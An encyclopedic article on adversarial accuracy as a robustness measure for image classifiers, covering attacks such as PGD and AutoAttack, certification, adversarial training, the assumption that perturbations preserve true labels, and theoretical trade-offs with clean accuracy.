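# Adversarial accuracy as a measure of robustness: its conflict with clean accuracy, invariance-based adversarial examples, and proposed replacements

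## What adversarial accuracy measures and what it assumes

Adversarial accuracy measures a classifier's robustness as the share of inputs it still labels correctly after an attacker has altered each one in the most damaging way a fixed limit allows. Researchers use it mainly in image recognition, where it is the usual figure for comparing defences against manipulated inputs. The measure assumes that no alteration within the limit changes the input's true class, so an altered picture of a 3 must still be a picture of a 3. If that assumption fails, an accurate classifier can score poorly, and a classifier that ignores real differences between classes can score well.

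### Classifiers, clean accuracy and adversarial examples

A classifier is a function *f* that takes an input *x* and returns one class from a fixed list. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) represents a greyscale image of *h* by *w* pixels as a vector of *hw* intensities between 0 and 1, and a colour image as a vector with three such values per pixel. A neural network turns this vector into one score per class, called logits, and predicts the class with the highest score. Most experiments on the subject use three public datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits in greyscale), CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) and ImageNet (larger photographs in 1,000 classes).

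Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered inputs that the classifier gets right. For inputs *x* with true class $c_x$ from a data distribution *D*,

$$a = \mathbb{E}_{(x,c_x)\sim D}\,[\mathbf{1}(f(x)=c_x)],$$

where $\mathbf{1}(\cdot)$ equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. In practice it is an average over a test set that played no part in training.

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. Christian Szegedy and colleagues pointed out in 2013 that image-recognition networks are vulnerable to them. Carlini and Wagner made Inception v3, an ImageNet network, misclassify images by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel, a change people cannot see. High clean accuracy does not protect a network from these attacks. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017)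 trained an MNIST network in the ordinary way to 99.2% accuracy, and a simple one-step attack cut its accuracy to 6.4%.

### How large a change is allowed

To say what counts as "slightly", researchers need a distance between the original *x* and the altered *x′*. They almost always take it from the family of $\ell_p$ norms,

$$\|x'-x\|_p = \Big(\sum_i |x'_i - x_i|^p\Big)^{1/p},$$

and three members of the family do nearly all the work.

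The $\ell_0$ distance, a limiting case of the formula, is the number of pixels that differ, regardless of how much each one changes. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) show a handwritten 3 that becomes a 5 when 20 pixels change, so the $\ell_0$ distance between the two images is 20.

The $\ell_2$ distance is ordinary straight-line distance. Switching one greyscale pixel from fully on to fully off is a change of 1.0. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, list other changes that fit within the same distance: ten pixels by 80 brightness levels out of 255, a hundred pixels by 25, or a thousand by 8.

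A limit on the size of a perturbation means little unless its norm is given. The $\ell_\infty$ distance is the largest change to any single value, so an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 8/255 lets an attacker change every pixel value by up to 8 levels at once. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values. Shifting all of them by 8/255 gives an $\ell_2$ distance of about 1.74, more than three times the usual $\ell_2$ limit of 0.5 for that dataset.

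The limit is called the perturbation budget, ε. The attacker may replace *x* with any point in the ε-ball *B*(*x*, ε), the set of all points within distance ε of *x*. Carlini and Wagner caution that none of these distances perfectly measures how similar two images look to a person, and they leave finding a better one to future work.

### The formula

Kim, Parviainen and Malde, in *Measuring Adversarial Robustness using a Voronoi-Epsilon Adversary*, define adversarial accuracy for any adversary region, meaning any set of points to which the attacker may move a given input. When that region is the ε-ball, they speak of standard adversarial accuracy:

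$$a_{std}(\varepsilon) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,c_x)\sim D}\,[\mathbf{1}(f(x^*)=c_x)], \qquad x^* = \arg\max_{x'\in B(x,\varepsilon)} L(x',c_x).$$

Here *L* is a loss, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. Kim and colleagues require the loss to be higher for every wrong prediction than for any right one, so *x*\* is misclassified whenever the ball contains a misclassified point. An input therefore adds to the score only if the classifier returns $c_x$ at every point of the ball.

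The complement is robust error, which Tramèr and colleagues write as

$$\mathcal{L}_\varepsilon(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\|\Delta\|\le\varepsilon} \mathbf{1}(f(x+\Delta)\neq y)\Big] = 1 - a_{std}(\varepsilon),$$

with *y* for the class of the original input. At ε = 0 the adversarial accuracy is simply the clean accuracy. It can only fall or stay level as ε grows, since a larger ball contains the smaller one. An image that the classifier gets wrong to begin with counts as a failure at every budget, because leaving the image alone is one of the attacker's options.

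### Attacks bound the number from above

It is impossible to check every point of a ball in 3,072 dimensions. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues note in *RobustBench*, a public benchmark and leaderboard for robust image classifiers, that computing exact adversarial accuracy for $\ell_p$-balls is NP-hard even for single-layer networks. The published figures are therefore bounds. Most come from attacks, which are algorithms that search the ball for a misclassified point. Finding one proves that the input is not robust, but an attack can miss a misclassified point that exists, so the share of inputs that survive is an upper bound on the true adversarial accuracy.

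Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the best-known attack. It starts at *x* or at a random point near it, computes how the loss would respond to a small change in each pixel, and moves every pixel a small step α in the direction that raises the loss. If the result has left the ball, the algorithm projects it back to the nearest point inside, and then it repeats the whole step:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{B(x,\varepsilon)}\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L)\big).$$

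The fast gradient sign method, which reduced the accuracy of the MNIST network above to 6.4%, takes a single step of size ε.

Measured adversarial accuracy depends on how thoroughly the attack searches. Mądry and colleagues trained an MNIST model to resist attacks at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.3. The same network's accuracy was 98.8% on clean images, 95.6% under the one-step attack, 93.2% under 40 steps of PGD, 91.8% under 100 steps, and 89.3% under 100 steps from 20 different starting points.

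PGD can also fail badly. The usual loss is cross-entropy, $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability that the network gives to the correct class. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, point out that when $p_y$ is very close to 1, the gradient rounds to zero and the attack has no direction to follow. Multiplying all the logits by a large constant produces this effect without changing any prediction, so a network can look robust just because its logits are large. Cross-entropy can also be higher at a point the network classifies correctly than at one it misclassifies. Suppose the probabilities at one point are 0.40 for the correct class and 0.30 for each of two others, and at another point 0.45 for the correct class and 0.55 for one other. The loss is higher at the first point, so an attack that maximises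 the loss can end there and miss the error at the second.

Croce and Hein's remedy is AutoAttack, an ensemble of four attacks that needs no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one using cross-entropy and the other a loss that is unaffected by rescaling the logits. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that causes a misclassification. The fourth, Square Attack, uses random search instead of gradients. An input counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. AutoAttack gave a lower accuracy than the original paper reported for all but one of 49 published deterministic models, and for 13 of them it was more than ten percentage points lower. One CIFAR-10 defence had 89.48% accuracy against the cross-entropy attack alone but 0.00% against the full ensemble; its original paper had reported 31.4%.

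The accuracy measured with AutoAttack is still an upper bound, since stronger attacks may exist that nobody has found yet (*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, 2026). Croce and colleagues report that AutoAttack reduced one CIFAR-10 model's accuracy to 18.50%, compared with 52.4% in the paper that proposed the model. Square Attack alone, restarted 30 times, then reduced it to 7.40%.

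### Certification bounds it from below

The other way to measure adversarial accuracy is to prove that the ball around an input contains no misclassified point. Certified accuracy is the share of inputs for which such a proof exists and the prediction is correct. Cohen and colleagues distinguish exact methods, which always determine whether a damaging perturbation exists but do not scale to large networks, from conservative methods, which either certify an input or leave it uncertified. A conservative method may fail to certify a robust input, so its figure is a lower bound on adversarial accuracy.

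Interval bound propagation is a simple conservative method. It starts with the lowest and highest value each pixel can take within the budget, then computes lower and upper bounds on the value of each unit in the network, layer by layer. If the lower bound on the correct class's score exceeds the upper bound on every other class's score, no perturbation in the ball can change the prediction. The intervals widen from layer to layer, so the test often fails on networks that were not trained for it.

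Randomized smoothing certifies a modified classifier instead. Lecuyer and colleagues proposed it as a provable defence, and Cohen and colleagues then proved a tight $\ell_2$ guarantee for it, meaning that no larger radius follows from the class probabilities alone. The smoothed classifier returns whichever class the original network predicts most often when one adds random Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to the input. If the top class comes up with probability at least $p_A$ and every other class with probability at most $p_B$, the smoothed prediction is constant within the $\ell_2$ radius

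$$R = \tfrac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.5, $p_A$ = 0.9 and $p_B$ = 0.1, the radius is about 0.64. One has to estimate the probabilities by sampling, so the guarantee holds with very high probability and not with certainty.

When both bounds are available, they can be close. The MNIST model that did best in Croce and Hein's tests had a verified accuracy of 93.32% and an accuracy of 93.96% under AutoAttack, so its true adversarial accuracy lies between those figures. Bounds this close are unusual. Croce and colleagues report only the upper bound on their leaderboard because, they say, certified figures are often far below the true value for models not trained for certification.

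### Training for the measure

The same worst case serves as a training objective. Ordinary training adjusts the network's parameters θ to lower the average loss on clean inputs. Mądry and colleagues replace the clean input with the worst point of the ball:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

For each batch of images, adversarial training uses PGD to approximate the inner maximum, then updates the parameters to lower the loss at the points PGD found. Each perturbed image keeps the original image's label *y*. On CIFAR-10, at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255, a network trained this way had 45.8% accuracy against 20 steps of PGD. Its clean accuracy was 87.3%, compared with 95.2% for a network of the same design with ordinary training. Networks that were too small ended up predicting one fixed class for every input. Such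 a constant classifier has the same adversarial and clean accuracy at any budget, about 10% on ten equally common classes.

Because PGD may miss the point with the highest loss, adversarial training minimises a lower bound on the worst-case loss. Certified training minimises an upper bound, computed for example by interval propagation. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, describe the best current certified methods as mixtures of the two. All of these methods approximate the same worst-case loss, with the same fixed label.

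### The assumption about labels

The formula compares the prediction at the altered point *x*\* with the label of the original point, without checking that this label is still correct at *x*\*. In *RobustBench*, Croce and colleagues state the premise that the perturbation set is typically one in which every altered input still has *y* as its true label. They take their budgets from the literature, where they are "chosen such that the true label should stay the same". The budgets are 8/255 in $\ell_\infty$ and 0.5 in $\ell_2$ for CIFAR-10, and 4/255 in $\ell_\infty$ for ImageNet. Whether these budgets do preserve the true label on a given dataset is an empirical question. Kim and colleagues call the premise that some single ε is adequate for all inputs an "implicit assumption".

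The failure is easy to see when the perturbation budget is very large. Mądry and colleagues criticise an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7, measured only against the one-step attack. When every pixel can change by more than half the brightness range, an attacker can turn any image into the same uniform grey. The classifier must assign that grey image to one class, so it fails on every image from the other classes. With ten equally common classes, its true accuracy cannot exceed 10%. The weak attack was part of the mistake, but accuracy at this budget would be uninformative even under a stronger attack, because a uniform grey image contains nothing to classify.

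Deciding whether a label has changed requires a source of true labels for altered inputs as well as those in the dataset. Tramèr and colleagues call this source the oracle, $\mathcal{O}$. It assigns any input its true class, or a "garbage" label if the input, like the grey square, belongs to no class. In their experiments, a group of people serves as the oracle, and an image has changed class if more than 70% of them agree on a new label. In the broadest sense, an adversarial example is any input made so that $f(x^*) \neq \mathcal{O}(x^*)$. This definition is hard to use because people must judge every candidate, so researchers adopted the ε-ball as a substitute that requires no new human judgements.

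One can use the oracle to check the substitute case by case for an input that the classifier gets right and one altered version of it inside the ball, provided the oracle gives the altered version a proper class.

| True class | Prediction | Is the classifier right at the altered point? | Standard adversarial accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| unchanged | unchanged | yes | counts it as correct |
| unchanged | changes | no | counts it as an error |
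| changes | unchanged | no | counts it as correct |
| changes | changes to the new true class | yes | counts it as an error |

The measure is wrong in the last two rows. Suppose the attacker redraws a 3 as a 5 within the budget. Because $c_x$ is still 3, the formula counts the correct prediction, 5, as a failure and the wrong prediction, 3, as a success. A redrawn image that the classifier still labels 3 is an invariance-based adversarial example. (If the classifier predicts some third class, say 8, the formula correctly records an error, but only by coincidence.) When the label-preservation assumption holds, neither of these rows can occur inside the ball and the measure is sound.

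Some recent work defines adversarial perturbations to exclude those that change the true label, as in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025). *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (2025) notes that standard robust error is only an upper bound on a classifier's vulnerability to label-preserving attacks, since it also counts cases in which the prediction correctly changed with the true label. Robust error also misses cases in which the prediction should have changed but did not. A better search for adversarial examples or a tighter proof of robustness cannot correct either problem, because both use the original label. For example, if the ball around a 3 contains a legible 5, a certificate that the prediction is 3 throughout the ball proves that the classifier misreads the 5.

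## Why the measure can conflict with clean accuracy even without generalisation error

Adversarial training lowered the clean accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network by about eight points. Generalisation error, the gap between a network's accuracy on its training images and on new ones, explains this loss poorly. If the loss came from having too few training images, adding more should have reduced it. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) reports the opposite pattern. With small training samples, adversarial training improved clean accuracy, most clearly on MNIST. The benefit shrank as images were added, and on the full datasets the adversarially trained networks were less accurate than ordinary ones.

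A thought experiment can rule out generalisation error completely, which no experiment on a finite dataset can do. Suppose we know the data distribution exactly and can use any function as a classifier. Clean accuracy and adversarial accuracy then each have a highest attainable value, and we can ask whether a single classifier reaches both.

### Two points on a line

An example distribution has only two possible inputs. The input 0 belongs to class A and occurs with probability 0.6, and the input 1 belongs to class B and occurs with probability 0.4. The ε-ball around 0 runs from −ε to ε, and the ε-ball around 1 runs from 1 − ε to 1 + ε.

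For ε below 0.5, the two intervals do not touch. A classifier that predicts A to the left of 0.5 and B everywhere else is correct at every point in both intervals, so its clean and adversarial accuracy are both 100%.

At ε = 0.5 the intervals share the point 0.5, and at larger ε they share a segment. Any class the classifier assigns to a shared point is wrong for one of the two inputs. The classifier can at best protect the more common class, which gives an adversarial accuracy of 60%. Doing so does not reduce clean accuracy as long as ε is below 1. At ε = 0.7, for example, a classifier can predict A from −0.7 to 0.7 and B everywhere else. It labels both 0 and 1 correctly and resists every attack on 0.

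At ε = 1, the inputs 0 and 1 each lie within the interval around the other. A classifier with perfect clean accuracy predicts A at 0 and B at 1, so an attack on either input succeeds by moving it to the other, and adversarial accuracy is 0%. To reach 60% adversarial accuracy, the classifier must predict A at both inputs, which lowers its clean accuracy from 100% to 60%.

| Budget | Best adversarial accuracy | Best adversarial accuracy with perfect clean accuracy | Best clean accuracy at the best adversarial accuracy |
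|---|---|---|---|
| ε < 0.5 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5 ≤ ε < 1 | 60% | 60% | 100% |
| ε ≥ 1 | 60% | 0% | 60% |

When ε is at least 1, the attacker can change the true class. Every input that occurs at 1 belongs to B, so a classifier that answers B there is right, but under the formula this counts as an error if the attack began at 0. When ε is between 0.5 and 1, the attacker can reach points like 0.5, where no input ever occurs and the distribution does not determine the class. Adversarial accuracy still ranks some classifiers above others in this range. At ε = 0.7, a classifier that divides the line at the midpoint, surely the natural choice, has an adversarial accuracy of 0% because each interval extends past 0.5, and only an off-centre boundary reaches 60%.

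### Overlapping balls, and clean points inside them

The same two thresholds apply in any number of dimensions. If two inputs of different classes are at most 2ε apart, their balls overlap (the midpoint lies in both), so no classifier is robust at both. If they are at most ε apart, each lies inside the other's ball, so a classifier that is robust at one must misclassify the other.

Overlap alone lowers the best adversarial accuracy but never makes it conflict with clean accuracy. If every input has one definite class and inputs of different classes are always more than ε apart, any classifier with the best attainable adversarial accuracy can be modified to reach 100% clean accuracy without losing robustness. The modified classifier predicts the true class at every input that can occur and keeps the original predictions elsewhere. Robust inputs stay robust because the ball around each one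 contains no inputs of another class, so the new predictions inside that ball match the old ones.

A conflict therefore requires a clean point inside the ball of a point from another class, but such a point does not guarantee a conflict. Suppose the data consist of a class-A input at 0, which has probability 0.8, a class-B input at 1.5 and a class-C input at 1.8, and that ε is 1. The B and C inputs lie inside each other's balls, but both balls also overlap the ball of the far more common A input. The highest possible adversarial accuracy is 80%, which a classifier reaches by being robust only at 0, and it can do that while labelling all three inputs correctly.

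Kim and colleagues give an example in the plane, with straight-line distance, that includes a class-A point at (1, 1) and a class-B point at (2, 1). The points are 1 apart, so at ε = 1.0 the attacker can move the first exactly onto the second. A classifier chosen for its adversarial accuracy might then predict A throughout the ball around (1, 1) and get (2, 1) wrong, or do the reverse. Here too the true class changes, because Kim and colleagues assume that each data point has a unique class. They attribute the trade-off to the overlap of the balls around the two points. This is slightly too broad, because the balls still overlap at ε = 0.7, but a classifier can be robust at one point and label the other correctly.

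A smaller budget avoids the problem, but Kim and colleagues point out that the same budget applies to every point. Their example also has a point at (−2, 1), well away from the other class, and at ε = 0.5 the measure leaves out everything at a distance between 0.5 and 1.0 from it. The closest pair of points in the dataset thus limits the test distance for all the others. Their remedy, the Voronoi-epsilon adversary, keeps the large budget but stops the attacker from moving closer to another data point than to the original.

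### Alternating intervals

The conflict can affect every input at once. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, construct such a case to motivate a training method called TRADES. They begin by splitting the robust error of a two-class classifier into two parts:

$$\mathcal{R}_{rob}(f) = \mathcal{R}_{nat}(f) + \mathcal{R}_{bdy}(f).$$

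The natural error $\mathcal{R}_{nat}$ is one minus the clean accuracy. The boundary error $\mathcal{R}_{bdy}$ is the share of inputs that the classifier gets right but that lie within ε of its decision boundary, the surface where its prediction switches. The split is exact because an attack succeeds either on an input the classifier already gets wrong or on one it gets right but the attacker can push across the boundary.

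In their example, inputs are uniformly distributed on the line from 0 to 1, which is divided into intervals of length ε. All inputs in the first interval are negative, all in the second are positive, and the classes keep alternating. With ε = 0.1, there are ten intervals, five of each class.

The Bayes classifier gives each input its most probable class under the data distribution. Here it matches the alternating labels exactly, so its natural error is 0. But every input is within ε of the edge of its interval, so an attacker can always move it into a neighbouring one. The classifier's boundary error and robust error are therefore both 1. A classifier that answers "positive" everywhere has no decision boundary, so its boundary error is 0, and its natural error and robust error are both 1/2.

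No classifier has a lower robust error than that. Each negative input *x* forms a pair with the positive input *x* + ε, exactly ε away. A classifier that is robust at one input in a pair gets the other wrong, so it can be robust at no more than half of all inputs. A classifier that reaches half is robust at one input in essentially every pair and misclassifies the other even without an attacker. Its clean accuracy is therefore 50%, the same as random guessing.

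Each interval contains a single class, so the perturbation is certain to change the true class. All of the Bayes classifier's boundary error therefore comes from counting correct answers as errors.

TRADES carries the split over into training. Its objective is

$$\min_f\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\phi(f(X)Y) + \max_{X'\in B(X,\varepsilon)} \phi\big(f(X)f(X')/\lambda\big)\Big],$$

where *f* is now a real-valued score whose sign gives the class, *Y* is +1 or −1, and φ is a loss that falls as its argument rises. The first term rewards accuracy. The other rewards giving *X* and the perturbed *X′* scores of the same sign, and it does not use the label at all. Zhang and colleagues note that on the alternating intervals the solution tends to the Bayes classifier as λ grows and to the constant classifier as λ shrinks to 0. So λ sets how much accuracy to give up, and in this example what one buys with it is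 indifference to real changes of class.

### Many weak features against one strong one

Intervals exactly as wide as the budget are an artificial arrangement. Tsipras and colleagues obtain the conflict from something closer to ordinary data, in which many features each carry a little information about the class. The label *y* is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first feature agrees with it with probability *p*, which is at least 1/2:

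$$x_1 = \begin{cases} +y & \text{with probability } p,\\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p,\end{cases} \qquad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y, 1).$$

The other *d* features are independent draws from a normal distribution with variance 1 and a small mean η*y*, which has the same sign as the label *y*. Each feature alone barely predicts the label, but their average predicts it well because averaging reduces the noise and preserves the mean. With *d* = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the average has mean 0.03*y* and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign matches the label 99.9% of the time, compared with 95% for the first feature alone if *p* = 0.95.

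An attacker with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 2η, here 0.06, can subtract 2η*y* from each weak feature, which changes its mean from η*y* to −η*y*. The weak features then have the same distribution as they would for the opposite label, so the averaging classifier's accuracy falls from 99.9% to 0.1%. The first feature is either +1 or −1, so a change of 0.06 cannot flip its sign.

The theorem covers every classifier, not just the averaging one. If clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ, then adversarial accuracy at any $\ell_\infty$ budget of 2η or more is at most

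$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta.$$

For *p* = 0.95 the bound is 19δ. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy therefore has at most 19% adversarial accuracy, and one with 96% has at most 76%.

The proof considers only the attacker just described. Sort inputs by whether the first feature and the weak features point to the same label. On clean data the weak features always come from the distribution that belongs to the true label, so the two sources agree with probability *p* and disagree with probability 1 − *p*. Let α be the classifier's average error rate when they agree and β its average error rate when they disagree. When they disagree on clean data, the weak features are the ones to trust, so β is how often the classifier sides with the first feature instead. Clean error is then

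$$p\alpha + (1-p)\beta \le \delta.$$

The attack reverses the weak features. Inputs on which the sources agreed now show disagreement, and the right answer is the one the first feature gives. The classifier chooses that answer with probability β. Inputs on which they disagreed now show agreement on the wrong label, and the classifier escapes only if it makes what would have been an error on clean data, with probability α. Its adversarial accuracy against this attacker is

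$$p\beta + (1-p)\alpha \;\le\; \frac{p}{1-p}\big[(1-p)\beta + p\alpha\big] \;\le\; \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta,$$

where the first inequality uses *p* ≥ 1/2. The numbers make the squeeze visible. With *p* = 0.95 and at most 1% clean error, β can be no more than 0.01/0.05 = 0.2. So the classifier sides with the first feature at most a fifth of the time when the sources disagree, and after the attack they disagree for 95% of inputs. That gives 0.95 × 0.2 = 19%.

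The bound is tight at δ = 1 − *p*, where a classifier that uses only the first feature has clean and adversarial accuracy of *p*. Tsipras and colleagues also show that for a soft-margin support vector machine (a standard linear classifier), with η at least 4/√*d* and *p* at most 0.975, minimising the ordinary loss gives over 99% clean accuracy and under 1% adversarial accuracy. Minimising the adversarial loss gives *p* on both, because it puts zero weight on every weak feature. A weak feature with positive weight helps on clean data, but after the attacker moves it by 2η, it contributes to the wrong answer on average.

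The true class is harder to identify here than on the intervals. Either label can produce any combination of weak features, so the features give only class probabilities, which the attack changes drastically. Suppose a positive input with *d* = 10,000 has a first feature of +1 and weak features that average 0.03, and the attacker moves that average to −0.03. Fewer than one in a million natural inputs with the new values would be positive. The Bayes classifier therefore predicts "negative", which counts as an error under the formula because the original label was positive. Tsipras and colleagues instead regard the weak features as "non-robust", the sort of pattern a model exploits and a person does not notice. They treat the label as a property of the object, so altering the numbers does not change it. Their theorem holds under either interpretation, but the interpretations differ on whether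 the lost adversarial accuracy is a fault in the classifier.

### Computing the best attainable adversarial accuracy

The pairing argument for the alternating intervals works for any distribution. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, turn it into an exact formula for two equally common classes. Optimal transport studies the cheapest way to pair up the probability mass of one distribution with that of another. Let a pair cost 0 if the two ε-balls overlap and 1 if they do not, and let *C* be the lowest average cost of pairing all of class A with all of class B. Then the lowest robust error of any classifier is

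$$\min_f \mathcal{L}_\varepsilon(f) = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - C).$$

Suppose each class has 100 points, and at most 30 conflicting pairs can be formed using each point no more than once. Then *C* is 0.7 and the lowest robust error is 15%, or 30 points out of 200. The error cannot be lower because any classifier fails on at least one point in each pair. The König–Egerváry theorem from graph theory shows that this bound can be reached. When conflicts run only between two groups, the largest number of separate conflicting pairs equals the smallest number of points whose removal ends all conflict. After those 30 points are removed, the remaining class-A balls do not touch the remaining class-B balls, so a classifier can be right throughout all of them. On a real dataset, one calculates the distances between points of different classes, marks those of at most 2ε as conflicts, and runs a standard matching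 algorithm. On the alternating intervals, the whole of one class pairs with the whole of the other, so *C* is 0 and the formula gives the robust error of 1/2 found above.

*Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) extends the transport approach with explicit bounds that exploit the geometry of high-dimensional data. More classes, and classes of unequal frequency, need a different tool, which Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker*, supply for any finite set of examples. They draw a conflict hypergraph, a network whose links can join more than two points. Each example is a point, and a link joins any set of examples from different classes whose balls all share some location. The classifier may choose its answer at random. Write $p_v$ for the probability of example *v*, and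 $q_v$ for the chance that the classifier answers correctly at the worst location in the ball of *v*. The best adversarial accuracy is the solution of a linear program:

$$\max_q \sum_v p_v q_v \quad\text{subject to}\quad q_v \ge 0, \quad \sum_{v\in e} q_v \le 1 \;\text{ for every link } e.$$

The constraint holds because the probabilities of the different answers at the shared location cannot sum to more than 1. For the two points on the line at ε = 0.5 or above, the program is to maximise $0.6q_0 + 0.4q_1$ subject to $q_0 + q_1 \le 1$. The maximum is 60%, reached at $q_0 = 1$ and $q_1 = 0$.

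With three classes, the best possible adversarial accuracy can depend on whether the balls overlap only in pairs or all at once. Suppose three equally likely examples, one from each class, lie at the corners of a triangle with sides of length 1. At ε = 0.55 any two balls overlap, but no point lies in all three. A classifier can choose between the two classes with equal probability wherever two balls overlap, so each $q_v$ is 1/2 and adversarial accuracy is 50%. At ε = 0.6 the centre of the triangle lies in all three balls. The classifier must divide its probability among three classes there, so the best possible accuracy falls to a third. Dai and colleagues show that this distinction matters only if no class has a probability above 1/2. Otherwise the best strategy in both cases is to classify the most common example correctly throughout its ball.

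Listing every link can take too much computation for a large dataset, so Dai and colleagues also solve the program using only links that join a few examples, such as two or three. Leaving out constraints cannot lower the maximum, so the result is still a valid upper bound on adversarial accuracy.

These calculations use the original labels and the overlaps, not the true class at the shared location. They also do not measure the conflict with clean accuracy. For the two points on the line, the ceiling is 60% at both ε = 0.7 and ε = 1, but reaching it lowers clean accuracy only at ε = 1. A low ceiling shows that ε is large relative to the gap between classes. Whether clean accuracy must fall depends on whether points of different classes lie within ε of each other, and finding out how often they do requires measuring distances in real datasets.

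### Gaussian classes with unlimited data

Clean and adversarial accuracy do not always conflict, even when each class follows a normal distribution and every ball therefore contains possible inputs of both classes. Bhagoji and colleagues analyse two equally likely classes of this kind, with means μ and −μ and the same covariance matrix Σ, which describes how much the features vary and how they vary together. The best classifier at every budget ε is linear, meaning that it multiplies each feature by a weight and predicts the class from the sign of the sum. If the attacker's norm has the same shape as the spread of the data, the same weights are best at every budget. A larger ε then lowers adversarial accuracy, but no other classifier would do better, and clean accuracy is unaffected.

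If the shapes differ, the best weights depend on the budget ε. With independent features of equal variance and an $\ell_\infty$ attacker, the attacker can completely cancel any feature whose mean is smaller than ε in absolute value. The robust optimum gives these features zero weight even though they are informative on clean data, much as in the model of Tsipras and colleagues.

A preprint from October 2026 gives the corresponding result for straight-line distance and shows that a trained network really does incur the loss. Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, studies simplified transformers that receive labelled examples as part of their input and then classify a new one. For an $\ell_2$ budget ε smaller than the length of μ, the weights with the lowest robust error are

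$$w_\tau = (\Sigma + \tau I)^{-1}\mu, \qquad\text{where } \tau \text{ solves } \tau\,\|(\Sigma+\tau I)^{-1}\mu\|_2 = \varepsilon.$$

At ε = 0, τ is 0 and these are the weights of the ordinary Bayes classifier. If the features are independent, each weight is the feature's mean divided by its variance, so a feature that differs only slightly between the classes still gets a large weight if its variance is very low. A positive τ adds the same constant to every variance, which removes most of that feature's advantage.

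Kumano proves that a sufficiently deep network, adversarially trained on unlimited tasks with unlimited examples of each, ends up with these weights. Its clean error then exceeds the lowest possible clean error by a positive constant whenever ε is above 0 and μ has components in at least two directions with different variances. If those directions all have the same variance, adding τ rescales all the relevant weights equally, which doesn't raise the clean error. Kumano acknowledges using generative AI for key ingredients of the proofs, and the preprint is only days old, but the step that matters here is easy to check. The best clean weights are unique up to scale, and with two different variances $w_\tau$ points in another direction.

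An example with two independent features shows the size of the effect. The first has mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and the second has mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.25. Both means change sign for the other class. The best weights for clean accuracy are 1 and 8, which give 98.7% clean accuracy but only 40.5% adversarial accuracy at an $\ell_2$ budget of about 0.69. At that budget τ is 1, and the robust weights are 0.50 and 0.47. These raise adversarial accuracy to 69.6%, the highest any classifier can reach, but lower clean accuracy to 92.4%. Since the calculation uses the exact distribution, none of the 6.3-point loss is due to limited data or a poor choice of model.

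The perturbation here changes the features, and through them the class probabilities. The classifier with the best clean weights predicts, by definition, the more probable class at every point. So whenever an attack turns one of its correct answers into an error, it has moved the input to a point where the other class is more probable. This accounts for the entire drop in accuracy from 98.7% to 40.5%, and it is why one reply to these theorems is that the fault lies in the definition of robustness rather than in the classifier.

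## Whether the conflict occurs in real datasets at the budgets in use

A conflict of this kind could explain two losses seen in real networks. Networks trained to resist attacks are usually less accurate on clean images than ordinary networks, and their accuracy falls sharply on attacked images. As of April 2026, the most robust CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench has 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% adversarial accuracy at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255. RobustBench, published by Croce and colleagues, also covers ImageNet and the $\ell_2$ budget.

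| Dataset and budget | Network | Clean accuracy | Adversarial accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | most robust | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ 0.5 | most robust | 95.54% | 84.97% |
| CIFAR-10 | ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.00% at either budget |
| ImageNet, $\ell_\infty$ 4/255 | most robust | 78.62% | 59.68% |
| ImageNet | ordinary training | 76.52% | 0.00% |

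The ordinary networks in these tables are reference points and are much smaller than the $\ell_\infty$ leaders. The tables also include networks built to withstand noise and blur rather than an attacker, whose clean accuracy reaches 96.66% on CIFAR-10 and 81.38% on ImageNet. The $\ell_\infty$ leaders' clean accuracy is about three points lower on both datasets, and the gap to the best ordinary networks overall is larger.

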